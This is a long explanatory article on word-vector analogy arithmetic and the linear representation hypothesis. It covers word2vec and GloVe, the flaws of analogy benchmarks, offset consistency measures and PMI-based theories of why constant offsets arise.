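# From word-vector analogies to the linear representation hypothesis

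## Word vectors and the offset finding of 2013

A word vector, or word embedding, is a list of numbers that a computer model learns for a word from the words around it in text. The list often has several hundred entries, so each word is a point in a space with that many dimensions, and words with similar uses end up close together. In 2013 Mikolov, Yih and Zweig reported in *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations* that the differences between word vectors also carry meaning. For example, subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector whose nearest word is "queen".

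In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) think this result probably contributed to the prominence of the linear representation hypothesis, a much broader claim that neural networks represent features as directions in the space of their internal vectors. Features are properties of the input, such as the gender of a noun or the sentiment of a film review. The strong form of the hypothesis covers all the features a network uses, while the weak form covers only some. Many researchers who read or alter the internal state of language models assume the hypothesis is true, so it matters how far the evidence for it extends beyond a handful of word pairs.

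### Learning a vector from neighbouring words

Two ways of comparing vectors recur throughout the subject. The dot product multiplies matching entries and adds up the results. Cosine similarity divides the dot product by the lengths of both vectors, which leaves only the angle between them: 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle, −1 for opposite directions. Suppose that four words have vectors with just two entries:

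- man (1, 0)
- woman (1, 1)
- king (3, 0.2)
- queen (3.1, 1.1)

The dot product of "man" and "king" is 3 and that of "man" and "woman" is 1, partly because the vector for "king" is longer than the one for "woman". The cosines, which ignore length, are 0.998 and 0.707.

A simple model called skip-gram shows how such numbers come out of text. It keeps two vectors for each word, one for the word as input, v, and one for the word as a neighbour, u. As *Exploring phrase-compositionality in skip-gram models* (2016) sets out, the model gives the probability of finding word c near word w as

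P(c | w) = exp(u(c) · v(w)) / Σ exp(u(x) · v(w)),

where the sum runs over every word x in the vocabulary. The vectors start out random. Whenever "crown" turns up near "queen" in the training text, a small adjustment raises the dot product of u(crown) and v(queen) relative to the others. "King" and "queen" share many neighbours, so the adjustments push their input vectors in similar directions. Apart from the normalising sum, the logarithm of the probability is a dot product of two learned vectors, and for that reason researchers call models of this form log-bilinear.

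The sum takes a lot of computation when the vocabulary is large. *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* (2013) introduced negative sampling as one remedy. For each real neighbour, the procedure draws a few random words. Training then raises the real neighbour's score and lowers the random words' scores, without summing over the vocabulary.

### The finding, and the models built around it

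The vectors in which Mikolov, Yih and Zweig found their regularities came from a more complicated model than skip-gram. A recurrent language model reads a text one word at a time and predicts the next word. At each step it computes a hidden state

s(t) = f(U x(t) + W s(t−1)),

in which x(t) is a list of zeros with a single 1 in the place of the current word, s(t−1) is the hidden state from the step before, and f is a nonlinear function that squashes each entry into a fixed range. Multiplying U by x(t) simply picks out one column of U. That column is the word's vector, so the vectors were the input weights of a network with a nonlinear hidden layer.

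The difference between two word vectors is an offset. If the offset from "man" to "woman" is about the same as the offset from "king" to "queen", then adding the first to "king" should lead to "queen". With the vectors above,

king − man + woman = (3, 0.2) − (1, 0) + (1, 1) = (3, 1.2).

The cosine between (3, 1.2) and "queen" is 0.999, compared with 0.951 for "king", 0.928 for "man" and 0.919 for "woman", so the answer is "queen". The match is inexact, as it is in real models, because the offset from "man" to "woman" is (0, 1) and the offset from "king" to "queen" is (0.1, 0.9). The example is also simpler than real models because its second entry tracks gender. In learned vectors, the direction for gender usually combines many entries, none of which has a meaning of its own.

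Mikolov, Yih and Zweig called the result surprising because the model had no information about grammar or meaning beyond the text. It was trained to predict the next word, and nothing in the training required equal offsets. The same arithmetic worked for grammatical relations, such as "big" to "biggest", and for semantic ones, such as gender.

Mikolov, Chen and colleagues (2013), in *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, then built simpler models, which became known as word2vec. They wanted to speed up training and to make the offset arithmetic more accurate, using architectures that "preserve the linear regularities among words". Most of the computation in earlier networks went into the nonlinear hidden layer, and a recurrent model trained on 320 million words had taken about eight weeks on a single processor. By removing that layer, they could learn vectors from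 1.6 billion words in less than a day.

Word2vec comes in two architectures. The continuous bag-of-words model averages the vectors of the words around a gap, four before and four after in the best-performing version, and predicts the missing word from the average. It is called a "bag" because averaging discards word order. Skip-gram instead predicts the surrounding words from the one in the middle. Mikolov and colleagues trained it to predict words up to ten positions away on either side but sampled distant words less often, reasoning that they are usually less related to the central word.

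The offsets first appeared in a network with a nonlinear layer, so they cannot be just a by-product of leaving that layer out. The better-known results came later, from models that designers had chosen partly for doing well at this arithmetic, so those results are weak evidence that neural networks in general arrange concepts this way.

### Forerunners

Rumelhart and Abrahamson had proposed the same arithmetic forty years earlier, in *A Model for Analogical Reasoning* (1973). They suggested that people solve analogies as if concepts were points in a space. In their model, the ideal answer to "A is to B as C is to what?" lies at C + B − A, the fourth corner of a parallelogram, and the farther an available answer lies from that corner, the less often people should choose it. They introduced the idea with eight kinship terms, which they placed by hand on the corners of a cube so that the answer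 to "son is to daughter as uncle is to what?" falls exactly on "aunt".

To test the idea properly, they used a three-dimensional map of 30 mammals that Nancy Henley had derived from people's ratings of how different the animals were from one another. Thirty-five students ranked four candidate answers to each of thirty problems of the form "rat is to pig as goat is to what?" The students gave 70.9% of their first places to the candidate nearest the ideal point and 4.6% to the farthest one; random choice would give each candidate 25%. The parallelogram therefore had some evidence behind it as a theory of human judgement long before anyone applied it to vectors learned from text.

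Hinton (1986), in *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, added the idea that a network can learn the space for itself. He drew up two family trees of identical shape, one English and one Italian, which together had 24 people and 104 facts of the form "Colin has-aunt Jennifer". Each person was input as a single active unit, so the input contained no information about which people were similar. A layer of only six units then had to represent all 24 people. After the network was trained on 100 of the facts, one of the six units mainly distinguished English from Italian, another tracked generation, and a third tracked the branch of the family. The network got all four of the remaining facts right in one run and three in another. The same network appears in Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*.

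None of the six units encoded a person's sex. Hinton suggests this is probably because each of the twelve relationship words, such as "aunt" or "nephew", already fixes the sex of the answer, which makes the sex of the first person redundant. One of the units for relationships did encode sex. What a network represents depends on its training task, and learning family relations gave this network no reason to encode gender in its representation of people, even though gender is the standard example of a direction in word vectors.

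In 2013, Mikolov, Yih and Zweig obtained the geometry from running text alone, which was new. Rumelhart and Abrahamson's map had rested on human ratings, and Hinton's network had learned from a hand-made list of facts about two dozen people. The answer to each analogy also had to come from a vocabulary of about 82,000 words instead of from four candidates. Mikolov and colleagues mention an earlier hint from work on languages with many word endings, in which nouns with similar endings lay close together within a subspace of the vectors. The 2013 finding went well beyond that, because a single offset could be carried from one pair of words to another, for relations of meaning as well as grammar.

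### Transformers and their activations

Most current language models are transformers, which use more than one vector per word. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a starting vector for each. The vectors then pass through a series of layers, often dozens. Each layer computes an update for every position, partly from the vectors at other positions and partly from the vector at that position alone, and adds the update to the existing vector. The running total at each position is the residual stream. An activation is the vector that the network computes at a given layer for a given input. After the last layer, the model scores each token in its vocabulary by taking the dot product of the final activation with that token's unembedding vector, and it uses these scores to predict the next token.

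The word vector for "bank" is the same in every sentence, but the word's activation in a transformer can differ between a sentence about rivers and one about loans. Hinton used the same word in 1986 to argue that no process can go from word forms to meanings one word at a time, because the rest of the sentence is needed to determine which meaning applies. For the linear representation hypothesis, this dependence on context means that "the direction for gender" is an incomplete description until one says where in the network, and over which inputs, the direction is supposed to hold. Lee and colleagues argue that such claims are well defined only relative to a particular model, a location within it, a definition of the feature and a set of test data.

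### Four meanings of "linear"

Even with all of that fixed, "linear" is still ambiguous. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) calls the hypothesis "not one hypothesis but a family". Four meanings of "linear" need separate names, because evidence for one is often presented as evidence for another.

The offset meaning dates from 2013. It says that when pairs of inputs differ in one concept, the difference between their vectors is about the same for each pair: h(woman) − h(man) ≈ h(queen) − h(king), where h is the vector the model assigns to an input. Lee and colleagues set out a related definition from Park and colleagues (2024), in which the pairs for a concept all belong to one shared subspace.

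Under the probe meaning, the concept can be computed from the vector with a simple formula. A linear probe computes w · h + c, where h is the vector and researchers fit the weights w and the constant c to labelled examples. The probe classifies the vector as "feminine", for example, when the result is above zero.

The steering meaning concerns behaviour. Researchers add a steering vector d, scaled by a strength α, to h partway through a computation, and the output changes as intended, for instance from "he" to "she".

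The sum meaning is the most ambitious because it describes the whole activation as a sum, h ≈ a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + …, where each f is the fixed direction of one feature and each a is the amount of that feature in the current input. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) includes a strict version in which the features are linearly independent, so there can be no more features than the space has dimensions. Other versions of the hypothesis drop this condition.

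Even in two dimensions, one of these meanings can hold while another fails. If we add "prince" at (2, 0) and "princess" at (5, 1) to the earlier four words, a probe that checks whether the second entry exceeds 0.5 sorts all six words correctly by gender. But the offset between the pairs is not constant, and the offset arithmetic fails. It returns "queen" instead of "princess", because prince − man + woman gives (2, 1), which has a cosine of 0.992 with "queen" and only 0.965 with "princess".

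A property that a probe can read need not affect behaviour either. If the later layers of a network do not use the direction the probe found, adding a vector along it will change the probe's reading but not the output. A constant offset for gender also does not establish that the rest of the vector is a sum of features. The reverse inference is safer. If activations are sums of features, two inputs that differ only by a fixed amount of one feature must always differ by the same vector. Real words seldom differ in only one feature; "queen", for example, is also the name of a chess piece and a rock band.

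Park and colleagues proved that a suitable choice of inner product, which is a generalised dot product, unifies the subspace, probe and steering versions of the hypothesis. Their proof covers only the last layer of a model, just before the unembedding vectors, and Lee and colleagues warn against extending it to intermediate layers.

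## What the analogy tests measured

Before 2013, researchers usually judged word vectors by looking through lists of each word's nearest neighbours. Mikolov and colleagues wrote a test that produces a score instead, and it became the standard benchmark, known as the Google test set. It has 8,869 semantic and 10,675 syntactic questions. The team listed word pairs by hand for five semantic and nine syntactic relation types, then joined pairs of the same type into questions. For instance, a list of 68 large American cities and their states gave about 2,500 questions such as "Chicago is to Illinois as Stockton is to what?"

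A program answers "a is to b as c is to what?" with the word whose vector is nearest to b − a + c by cosine similarity. Only the expected word counts as correct, so a synonym is an error. The vocabularies run from tens of thousands of words to a million, so random guessing would almost never succeed. The program also excludes a, b and c from the search, so it can never answer "king" to a question that contains "king". Later checks showed that most of the scores depend on this exclusion.

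Scores differed widely between models. When each model was trained on the same 320 million words with 640 entries per vector, skip-gram correctly answered 55% of the semantic questions and 59% of the syntactic ones. The continuous bag-of-words model got 24% and 64%, and a recurrent network, the kind of model behind the original finding, got 9% and 36%. The evidence that offsets encode relations of meaning therefore rests mostly on skip-gram and later models. With 1,000 entries per vector and six billion words of text, skip-gram reached 66% overall.

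Accuracy depends even more on the relation than on the model. Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Linguistic Regularities in Sparse and Explicit Word Representations*, retested skip-gram alongside vectors made from plain word counts and reported results for each relation. The table shows their accuracies and the number of questions of each type, which is from Linzen (2016), *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*.

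| Relation | Example | Questions | Skip-gram | Count vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common capitals | Athens, Greece | 506 | 91% | 99% |
| All capitals | Astana, Kazakhstan | 4,524 | 78% | 93% |
| City and state | Chicago, Illinois | 2,467 | 57% | 65% |
| Currency | Angola, kwanza | 866 | 15% | 11% |
| Gender | brother, sister | 506 | 76% | 60% |
| Adjective to adverb | apparent, apparently | 992 | 24% | 14% |
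| Opposite by prefix | ethical, unethical | 812 | 37% | 29% |
| Comparative | great, greater | 1,332 | 86% | 78% |
| Superlative | easy, easiest | 1,122 | 57% | 63% |
| Present participle | think, thinking | 1,056 | 63% | 65% |
| Nationality | Switzerland, Swiss | 1,599 | 89% | 91% |
| Past tense | walking, walked | 1,560 | 66% | 49% |
| Plural nouns | dollar, dollars | 1,332 | 72% | 76% |
| Plural verbs | work, works | 870 | 71% | 56% |

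Capital cities account for 57% of the semantic questions, so a model that does well on capitals gets a high semantic score even if it does poorly on currencies.

Some of the wrong answers were closely associated with the word in the question but did not have the required relation to it. When Mikolov and colleagues used "copper" and "Cu" to ask for the symbol of uranium, their best model returned "plutonium". When they used "Berlusconi" and "Silvio" to ask for Putin's first name, it returned "Medvedev".

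### A sum of three similarities

Levy and Goldberg showed that the offset method can be rewritten without any offset. Suppose that every word vector has length 1, as in the experiments of Mikolov, Yih and Zweig. Then for any candidate word x,

cos(x, b − a + c) = (x · b − x · a + x · c) / |b − a + c|,

where the bars stand for the length of a vector. The denominator is the same for every candidate, so it has no influence on which one wins. Dot products of vectors of length 1 are cosines, and the winner is therefore the word that maximises

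cos(x, b) − cos(x, a) + cos(x, c).

To answer "man is to woman as king is to what?", one looks for a word that is similar to "woman" and "king" but dissimilar to "man". Levy and Goldberg find this version "much less puzzling" than the arithmetic. Researchers already knew that word vectors captured similarity well, and this version solves analogies by combining three similarities.

The new form also explains a kind of mistake, because one large term in a sum can outweigh the other two. For the question "London is to England as Baghdad is to what?", both kinds of vector produced "Mosul", a large Iraqi city, instead of "Iraq". With the count vectors, the cosines with "England", "London" and "Baghdad" give "Mosul" a total of 0.031 − 0.031 + 0.244 = 0.244, and "Iraq" a total of 0.049 − 0.038 + 0.206 = 0.217. "Iraq" is much more similar than "Mosul" to "England", which is the part of the question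 about being a country, but both of those similarities are too small to have much effect on the total compared with the similarity to "Baghdad".

Levy and Goldberg's remedy was to multiply and divide:

cos(x, b) · cos(x, c) / (cos(x, a) + 0.001).

The small constant prevents division by zero, and for skip-gram they first rescaled the cosines to lie between 0 and 1. The score now depends on the proportions between similarities instead of their absolute differences, and "Iraq" scores 0.259 to 0.236 for "Mosul". On the Google questions, the change raised skip-gram's accuracy from 63% to 67%.

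The multiplicative formula helped the count vectors far more, which are built without a neural network. Each entry stands for one neighbouring word in one position, for example "majesty" directly before the word. The entry holds the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of the two, which is the logarithm of how much more often they occur together than they would by chance, with negative values set to zero. Each vector has roughly 760,000 entries, but for half the words in the vocabulary at most 415 are nonzero. These vectors scored 45% on the Google set with the additive formula and 68% with the multiplicative one, slightly better than skip-gram. Levy and Goldberg concluded that skip-gram preserves patterns already present in the co-occurrence counts rather than discovering them, an idea that later researchers tried to make exact in theories of word vectors.

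That conclusion is better supported for the information in the vectors than for their geometry. The 68% came from multiplying similarities, which is not the same as moving along an offset. It is therefore evidence that word counts contain the information needed to solve analogies, but not that "king" and "queen" differ by the same vector as "man" and "woman". With the additive formula, which does correspond to an offset, the count vectors scored well below skip-gram.

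### Passing the test without parallel offsets

Even a correct answer from the additive formula does not require matching offsets. Consider four words with these vectors:

- man (1, 2, 0)
- woman (1, 2, 0.2)
- king (3, 1, 0)
- queen (3, 0.2, 0.1)

Here king − man + woman = (3, 1, 0.2). The cosine of this target is 0.998 with "king", 0.967 with "queen" and about 0.71 with both "man" and "woman". The program discards "king" and returns "queen", as long as no other word in the vocabulary is closer to the target. But the offset from "man" to "woman" is (0, 0, 0.2), the offset from "king" to "queen" is (0, −0.8, 0.1), and the cosine between the two offsets is only 0.12. The program returns "queen" because it is near "king". Reversing the offset, to king + man − woman, would still give a cosine of 0.963 with "queen", and the program would return the same word.

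Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020), in *Analogies minus analogy test*, give a formula for how much each ingredient contributes. Write d for the correct answer and leave the lengths of the vectors aside. Then

(c + b − a) · d = c · d + (b − a) · (d − c) + (b − a) · c.

The term c · d measures how similar the two words of the second pair are. The term (b − a) · (d − c) measures how well the two offsets agree, which the test is supposed to measure. The remaining term is the same for every candidate answer. In the example, the three values are 9.2, 0.02 and 0, so nearly the whole score comes from the similarity of "king" and "queen". Fournier and colleagues computed the same terms for real word2vec vectors on 40 relations. The agreement between offsets was positive on average for every relation, but it was almost always smaller than the similarity within the pair.

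Rogers, Drozd and Li (2017), in *The (too Many) Problems of Analogical Reasoning with Word Vectors*, also found that the method depends on vector similarity, and they argue against using it as a benchmark or as a model of how vectors encode relations. Even if the offset theory is right, though, we should expect some similarity within a pair. If "Paris" and "France" differ only in that one is a capital and the other a country, they should otherwise be alike. But they could also be alike without any consistent direction from countries to capitals.

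Linzen measured the effect in 2016 with a set of deliberately flawed methods. One ignores a and b and returns the nearest neighbour of c. It got 70% of the plural nouns right, because the closest word to a singular noun is usually its own plural. Another subtracts the offset instead of adding it, and still got 45% of the plurals. A high score on plurals is therefore poor evidence for a plural direction. The flawed methods did badly on superlatives, so the offset must account for some of the standard method's success there.

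Over the whole test set, the full method scored 60% with Linzen's main skip-gram vectors, trained on windows of five words to either side. Choosing the nearest neighbour of c would have scored 24%, and choosing the word most similar to b and c together, ignoring a, would have scored 31%. A second set of vectors, trained on windows of only two words, scored lower, at 53%, but beat the nearest-neighbour baseline by 42 points rather than 36. The second set is therefore better evidence for consistent offsets, although ranking by raw accuracy would have put it below the first.

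Linzen also reversed the questions, turning "a is to b as c is to d" into "b is to a as d is to c". The reversed questions use the same offsets with the sign changed, so accuracy should stay the same if the test measures offsets. Accuracy fell by 11 points on average, with larger drops for common capitals (from 90% to 53%) and for cities and states (from 69% to 17%). A relation that links many words to one, such as city to state, cannot have an exactly constant offset. If it did, two cities in Illinois would both equal "Illinois" minus that offset, and their vectors would be identical. Each country has one capital, so the drop for capitals must have another cause. Across relations, the changes in accuracy had a correlation of 0.72 with the changes in the nearest-neighbour baseline.

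### Why the question words have to go

In Linzen's simplest and most damaging check, the program could choose any word in the vocabulary, including the three in the question. It then returned c in 93% of cases and b in another 5%. When no words are excluded, king − man + woman is usually closest to "king". Fournier and colleagues found the same effect with other vectors. On grammatical inflections, the accuracy of word2vec fell from 69% to 10% when the question words were allowed as answers.

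As Linzen acknowledges, people who solve analogies also rule out the words in the question, so the exclusion is reasonable for getting answers but harder to defend for learning where the vectors are. The exclusion also matters for claims about biased analogies, since a program that is barred from repeating a word from the question has to return a different one.

One natural explanation is that offsets are short, so that adding one hardly moves the target away from c. Fournier and colleagues rule this out: the offsets are about as long as the word vectors themselves. They trace the problem to the angle between the offsets. For vectors of length 1, the correct answer d scores higher than c only if

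(b − a) · (d − c) > 1 − cos(c, d).

The right-hand side is half the squared length of d − c. If the two offsets are equally long, the condition therefore requires a cosine above 0.5 between them, or an angle of less than 60 degrees. In the word2vec vectors that Fournier and colleagues measured, the average cosine between offsets of the same relation was about 0.3 for inflections and lower for other types of relation. Real offsets usually differ too much in direction to bring the result closer to "queen" than to "king", but the exclusion rule hides this by ruling out "king" as an answer.

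### A wider range of relations

The Google set also leaves out most of the ways in which words can be related. Gladkova, Drozd and Matsuoka (2016), in *Analogy-based Detection of Morphological and Semantic Relations With Word Embeddings*, built a more balanced benchmark, the Bigger Analogy Test Set or BATS. It has 40 relations with 50 word pairs each, which give 99,200 questions in four groups of ten relations:

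- inflections, such as "student" and "students"
- derivations, in which an affix makes a new word, such as "able" and "unable"
- encyclopedic relations, or knowledge about the world, such as "Athens" and "Greece" or "dog" and "bark"
- lexicographic relations, such as synonyms, opposites, and parts and wholes.

BATS is easier than the Google set in some respects. It accepts several correct answers where they exist, so both "mammal" and "canine" count as a category for "dog", and its grammatical questions mostly avoid words that can be more than one part of speech. Gladkova and colleagues still found a large drop when they trained GloVe, a 2014 model that learns word vectors from co-occurrence counts. It answered 80.4% of the Google questions correctly, but only 28.5% of BATS. Lee and colleagues describe a drop from 75% to below 30%, but their 75% was reported when GloVe was introduced, for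 a different set of vectors. Comparing scores from the same vectors is cleaner and shows a larger drop.

The average combines very uneven results. In *Word Embeddings, Analogies, and Machine Learning* (Drozd, Gladkova and Matsuoka, 2016), skip-gram with the offset from a single pair correctly answered 61% of the inflection questions, 27% of the encyclopedic ones, 11% of the derivational ones and 9% of the lexicographic ones. GloVe was within five points of skip-gram in every group. Scores are thus lower on BATS than on the Google set mainly because the two tests include different relations. The method still worked fairly well on inflections, which make up much of the Google set.

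Drozd and colleagues then asked whether the missing relations were absent from the vectors or present but not found by the offset method. A single pair gives a noisy estimate of a relation because two words seldom differ in only one respect, so they averaged over each relation's example pairs, holding out two pairs at a time for testing. For skip-gram, this raised accuracy to 70% on inflections and 35% on encyclopedic relations, but only to 15% on derivations. Mikolov and colleagues had reported a similar gain, about ten points, from averaging ten examples.

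Drozd and colleagues did much better on derivations with another method. They trained a logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, to recognise the kind of word the answer should be, such as a noun ending in "-ness", and multiplied its estimate for each candidate by the candidate's similarity to c. With the same example pairs, accuracy rose from 15% to 46% on derivations and reached 87% on inflections. The classifier is a linear probe, and it picks out the right class of words although no single offset leads reliably from each word to its partner. The probe and offset meanings of "linear" therefore give different results on these data. Lexicographic relations improved only to 15%, perhaps because synonyms do not form a class that a classifier could learn.

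### Measuring the offsets themselves

One way to test for parallel offsets is to ignore distance and choose the word x for which x − c points most nearly in the same direction as b − a. When Levy and Goldberg tried this, skip-gram's accuracy on the Google set fell from 63% to 15%. On a different benchmark, which only requires ranking a few dozen word pairs that people have already selected, the same method scored 45%, against 38% for the usual one. Levy and Goldberg explain the difference by noting that direction alone leads from "king" to many female beings, most of them not royal. A short list of sensible candidates removes that problem. Poor results over the full vocabulary therefore do not establish that the offsets lack a common direction.

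To test whether a relation's offsets share a direction, Fournier and colleagues dropped the question-and-answer format. For each BATS relation, they computed the cosine between every two offsets and took the average. This average can be positive even when the words are wrongly matched. If all countries lie in one region of the space and all capitals in another, then every offset from a country to a capital points roughly the same way, including the one from "France" to "Beijing". The researchers therefore shuffled the second words within each relation and compared the correct pairs with the mismatched ones.

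Their pairing consistency score is the probability that two correctly matched offsets are more nearly parallel than two shuffled ones. It is 1 if the two kinds are perfectly separable and 0.5 if matching makes no difference. These are the averages for each group of ten relations:

| Group | Mean cosine, true pairs (word2vec) | Mean cosine, shuffled pairs (word2vec) | Consistency, word2vec | Consistency, GloVe |
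|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflections | 0.295 | 0.111 | 0.851 | 0.860 |
| Derivations | 0.156 | 0.088 | 0.679 | 0.710 |
| Encyclopedic | 0.198 | 0.170 | 0.559 | 0.623 |
| Lexicographic | 0.031 | 0.015 | 0.539 | 0.550 |

A cosine of 0.295 is an angle of 73 degrees. *Paraphrases do not explain word analogies* (Fournier and Dunbar, 2021) describes the directions as closer to perpendicular than parallel, but more alike than chance would make them. The parallelogram shown in many introductions to the subject is therefore a bad picture of any two individual word pairs.

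A relation's offsets are closer to their average than to one another. If the mean cosine between offsets is 0.295, the average of 50 of them has a typical cosine of about 0.56 with each one, because differences specific to individual words partly cancel out. This fits the gains that Drozd and colleagues got from averaging. The 0.56 figure calls for some caution, though, because the average of 50 unrelated offsets would still have a cosine of about 0.14 with each of them.

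Inflections do best under the controls. In both models, their offsets are clearly more parallel than those of shuffled pairs, although the high accuracy on plurals is due in large part to nearest neighbours. Derivations have moderately consistent offsets, even though they score little more than 10% on the standard analogy test. Encyclopedic relations score higher on that test, but in word2vec most of the agreement between their offsets remains after shuffling. Fournier and colleagues therefore attribute their success largely to the arrangement of whole classes, with countries in one region and capitals in another.

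Accuracy on lexicographic relations is barely above chance. Gladkova and colleagues found it unclear why these relations are so hard, but exact synonyms and opposites are hard because the relation holds in both directions. Since "sofa" is to "couch" as "couch" is to "sofa", a constant offset would have to equal its own negative, and only the zero vector does. Opposites such as "up" and "down" were still the easiest lexicographic relation on the standard test, presumably because each word is among the other's nearest neighbours.

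The standard test can also rank models wrongly. Fournier and colleagues included Numberbatch, a set of word vectors built from both text and a hand-built database of general knowledge. Its offsets were the most consistent of any model in all four groups, with a score of 0.924 for inflections. Yet it got only 36% of the usual analogy questions about inflections right, compared with 69% for word2vec. Fournier and colleagues also measured the starting vectors of two early transformers, BERT and GPT-2. Consistency for inflections was 0.821 in BERT and 0.651 in GPT-2, so some of the regularity is present before the first layer.

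The evidence is less clear for gender, the relation behind the "queen" example. Skip-gram answered 76% of the gender questions in the Google set correctly, while the best count-based model of Gladkova and colleagues got 25% of the male and female pairs in BATS right. BATS classes these pairs as encyclopedic, together with the sounds of animals and the colours of things. The average consistency of 0.559 covers all these different relations, so it doesn't show whether the offsets for gender in particular are parallel.

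## Why shallow word-vector models produce constant offsets

Skip-gram training adjusts the vectors of one word and one neighbour at a time, without ever comparing "king" and "queen" with "man" and "woman". Any agreement between offsets therefore has to come from the co-occurrence counts and the way the model compresses them. Most explanations start from a second 2014 paper by Levy and Goldberg, *Neural word embedding as implicit matrix factorization*, which showed that skip-gram with negative sampling implicitly approximates a table of PMI values, with one row for each word and one column for each neighbour.

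### The table behind skip-gram

Negative sampling trains the model to tell real neighbours from random words. If x is the dot product v(w) · u(c), the model's odds that c is a real neighbour of w are exp(x) to 1. Suppose w and c occur together 600 times in the training text, when chance alone would give 100. With five random words for each real neighbour, c also comes up about 500 times as a random partner of w. The best odds for this pair are 600 to 500, so the best value of x is log 1.2 = 0.18.

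With k random words for each real neighbour, the same reasoning gives

v(w) · u(c) = PMI(w, c) − log k.

In the example, the PMI is log 6 = 1.79 and log k is log 5 = 1.61. Researchers call the table of PMI minus log k values the shifted PMI matrix. Skip-gram "factorises" this matrix, meaning that the word vectors and the neighbour vectors form two smaller tables whose product approximates the large one.

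The derivation assumes that each dot product can take its best value independently of the others, as *Comprehend DeepWalk as Matrix Factorization* (2015) makes explicit. According to *InfiniteWalk* (2020), this requires vectors with at least as many entries as the vocabulary has words. Real vectors have far fewer entries, so their dot products can only approximate the best values. *Correspondence Analysis and PMI-Based Word Embeddings* (2024) describes this approximation as a weighted least-squares fit, in which the weight of each error depends on how often the two words occur together. In *Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies* (2018), Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst measured the errors for vectors trained on Wikipedia and found that they centred on zero and varied less for frequent pairs.

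GloVe fits a closely related table, the logarithms of the co-occurrence counts, and also learns a constant for each word. The recurrent network in which Mikolov, Yih and Zweig first found the offsets has a nonlinear hidden layer, so the factorisation result does not cover it.

### From equal ratios to equal offsets

When Pennington, Socher and Manning introduced GloVe in 2014, they suggested how a table of counts could contain analogies. For any neighbouring word, such as "he", we can compute the ratio of its probability near "man" to its probability near "woman". If the ratio is about the same for "king" and "queen", whatever the neighbour, then the analogy between the two pairs should hold. In *RAND-WALK*, Arora, Li and colleagues (2015) expect the ratio to be near 1 for neutral neighbours such as "food", above 1 for "he" or "Henry", and below 1 for "she" or "dress".

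PMI turns these ratios into differences. By definition,

PMI(w, c) = log [p(c | w) / p(c)],

where p(c | w) is the probability of finding c near w. Subtracting the PMI of "woman" from that of "man" cancels p(c):

PMI(man, c) − PMI(woman, c) = log [p(c | man) / p(c | woman)].

The table shows the calculation for three neighbours, with invented probabilities.

| Neighbour c | p(c given man) | p(c given woman) | p(c given king) | p(c given queen) | Ratio in both pairs | PMI difference in both pairs |
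|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| he | 0.04 | 0.005 | 0.024 | 0.003 | 8 | 2.08 |
| she | 0.004 | 0.032 | 0.002 | 0.016 | 1/8 | −2.08 |
| crown | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 1 | 0 |

"Crown" is fifty times as likely to appear near "king" as near "man", so the rows for those two words in the PMI table differ greatly in the "crown" column. It is also fifty times as likely near "queen" as near "woman", so their rows differ by the same amount in that column. The column shows no difference between "king" and "queen", or between "man" and "woman". If the king-to-man ratio equals the queen-to-woman ratio for every neighbouring word, the four rows form an exact parallelogram.

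The step from rows to learned vectors is short. Suppose that the dot products match the shifted PMI values exactly. The shift log k cancels in a difference, like p(c), so for every neighbour c

[v(man) − v(woman) − v(king) + v(queen)] · u(c) = 0.

The neighbour vectors u(c) normally span the whole space, so only the zero vector has a dot product of zero with all of them. The bracket must therefore be zero, which means the two offsets are equal. Ethayarajh and colleagues prove this for skip-gram, and they also prove the converse, that equal offsets require equal ratios.

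The result also helps explain how a nonlinear model produces linear arithmetic. Skip-gram's probabilities depend on the exponentials of dot products, so adding vectors corresponds to multiplying probabilities, and a constant ratio becomes a constant offset. But the proof relies on an exact fit, which real models do not achieve, and on ratios that match exactly in the text. These ratios cannot match for every neighbouring word. For example, "chess" should be more likely near "queen" than its frequency near "woman" would suggest, because of the chess piece.

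### Surviving the compression

If the ratios matched exactly, linear compression would preserve the parallelogram. In an ordinary least-squares fit with fixed neighbour vectors, each word's short vector is its full row of PMI values multiplied by the same matrix. Multiplication by a matrix preserves sums and differences, so a parallelogram of rows becomes a parallelogram of short vectors, whatever their size. Allen and Hospedales (2019) point out in *Analogies Explained* that word2vec's mapping is not exactly linear, but assume it is close enough.

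Fournier and Dunbar checked this on 100 million characters of Wikipedia. They trained skip-gram with settings chosen to make it as close as possible to a direct factorisation, then compared each learned vector with the one predicted by a linear mapping from the PMI table. The correlation averaged 0.64 across the ten thousand most frequent words and was 0.825 for "king". They conclude that the assumption may hold well enough, though the relation is clearly not perfectly linear.

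Errors in the fit are a more serious problem. When Arora and colleagues fitted vectors directly to PMI, the dot products were off by 17% on average. Solving an analogy involves six dot products, and the best answer usually beats the second best by only a small margin. The errors could therefore be larger than the difference between "queen" and some other word, yet the arithmetic often works.

They argue that having few dimensions averages out the noise. Each neighbour c gives one noisy equation, in which the dot product of the offset between two words and the vector for c equals the log ratio for that relation plus an error. The 68,430-word vocabulary in their experiments gives 68,430 equations, but only 300 unknowns if the vectors have 300 entries. Solving for the offset is then a linear regression with far more data than unknowns, so the errors partly cancel. They prove that with n words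 and d dimensions, the relative error is multiplied by the square root of d/n, which is about 0.07 here.

The proof requires that the word vectors spread out over all the dimensions, with no directions in which they hardly vary, and that the errors not line up with the directions in which the vectors vary most. To check the first condition, Arora and colleagues compared the typical spread of each model's vectors with the spread in the direction where they vary least. The ratio was 1.4 for GloVe, 3.1 for skip-gram and 10.1 for the continuous bag-of-words model, and they regard all of these as small enough. The second condition is more doubtful for a word with two meanings. For example, the chess sense of "queen" affects "bishop", "pawn" and "checkmate" together, and averaging does not remove errors that are all in the same direction.

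### A random walk through topics

Levy and Goldberg's derivation needs very high-dimensional vectors, so Arora and colleagues also wanted to explain why low-dimensional vectors fit PMI. They model text generation as a slow random walk by a "discourse vector", which represents the current topic. At each step, a word appears with probability proportional to the exponential of the dot product between its vector and the discourse vector. Their main assumption is that word vectors are isotropic, or spread evenly in all directions, which makes the normalising sum nearly the same for every topic.

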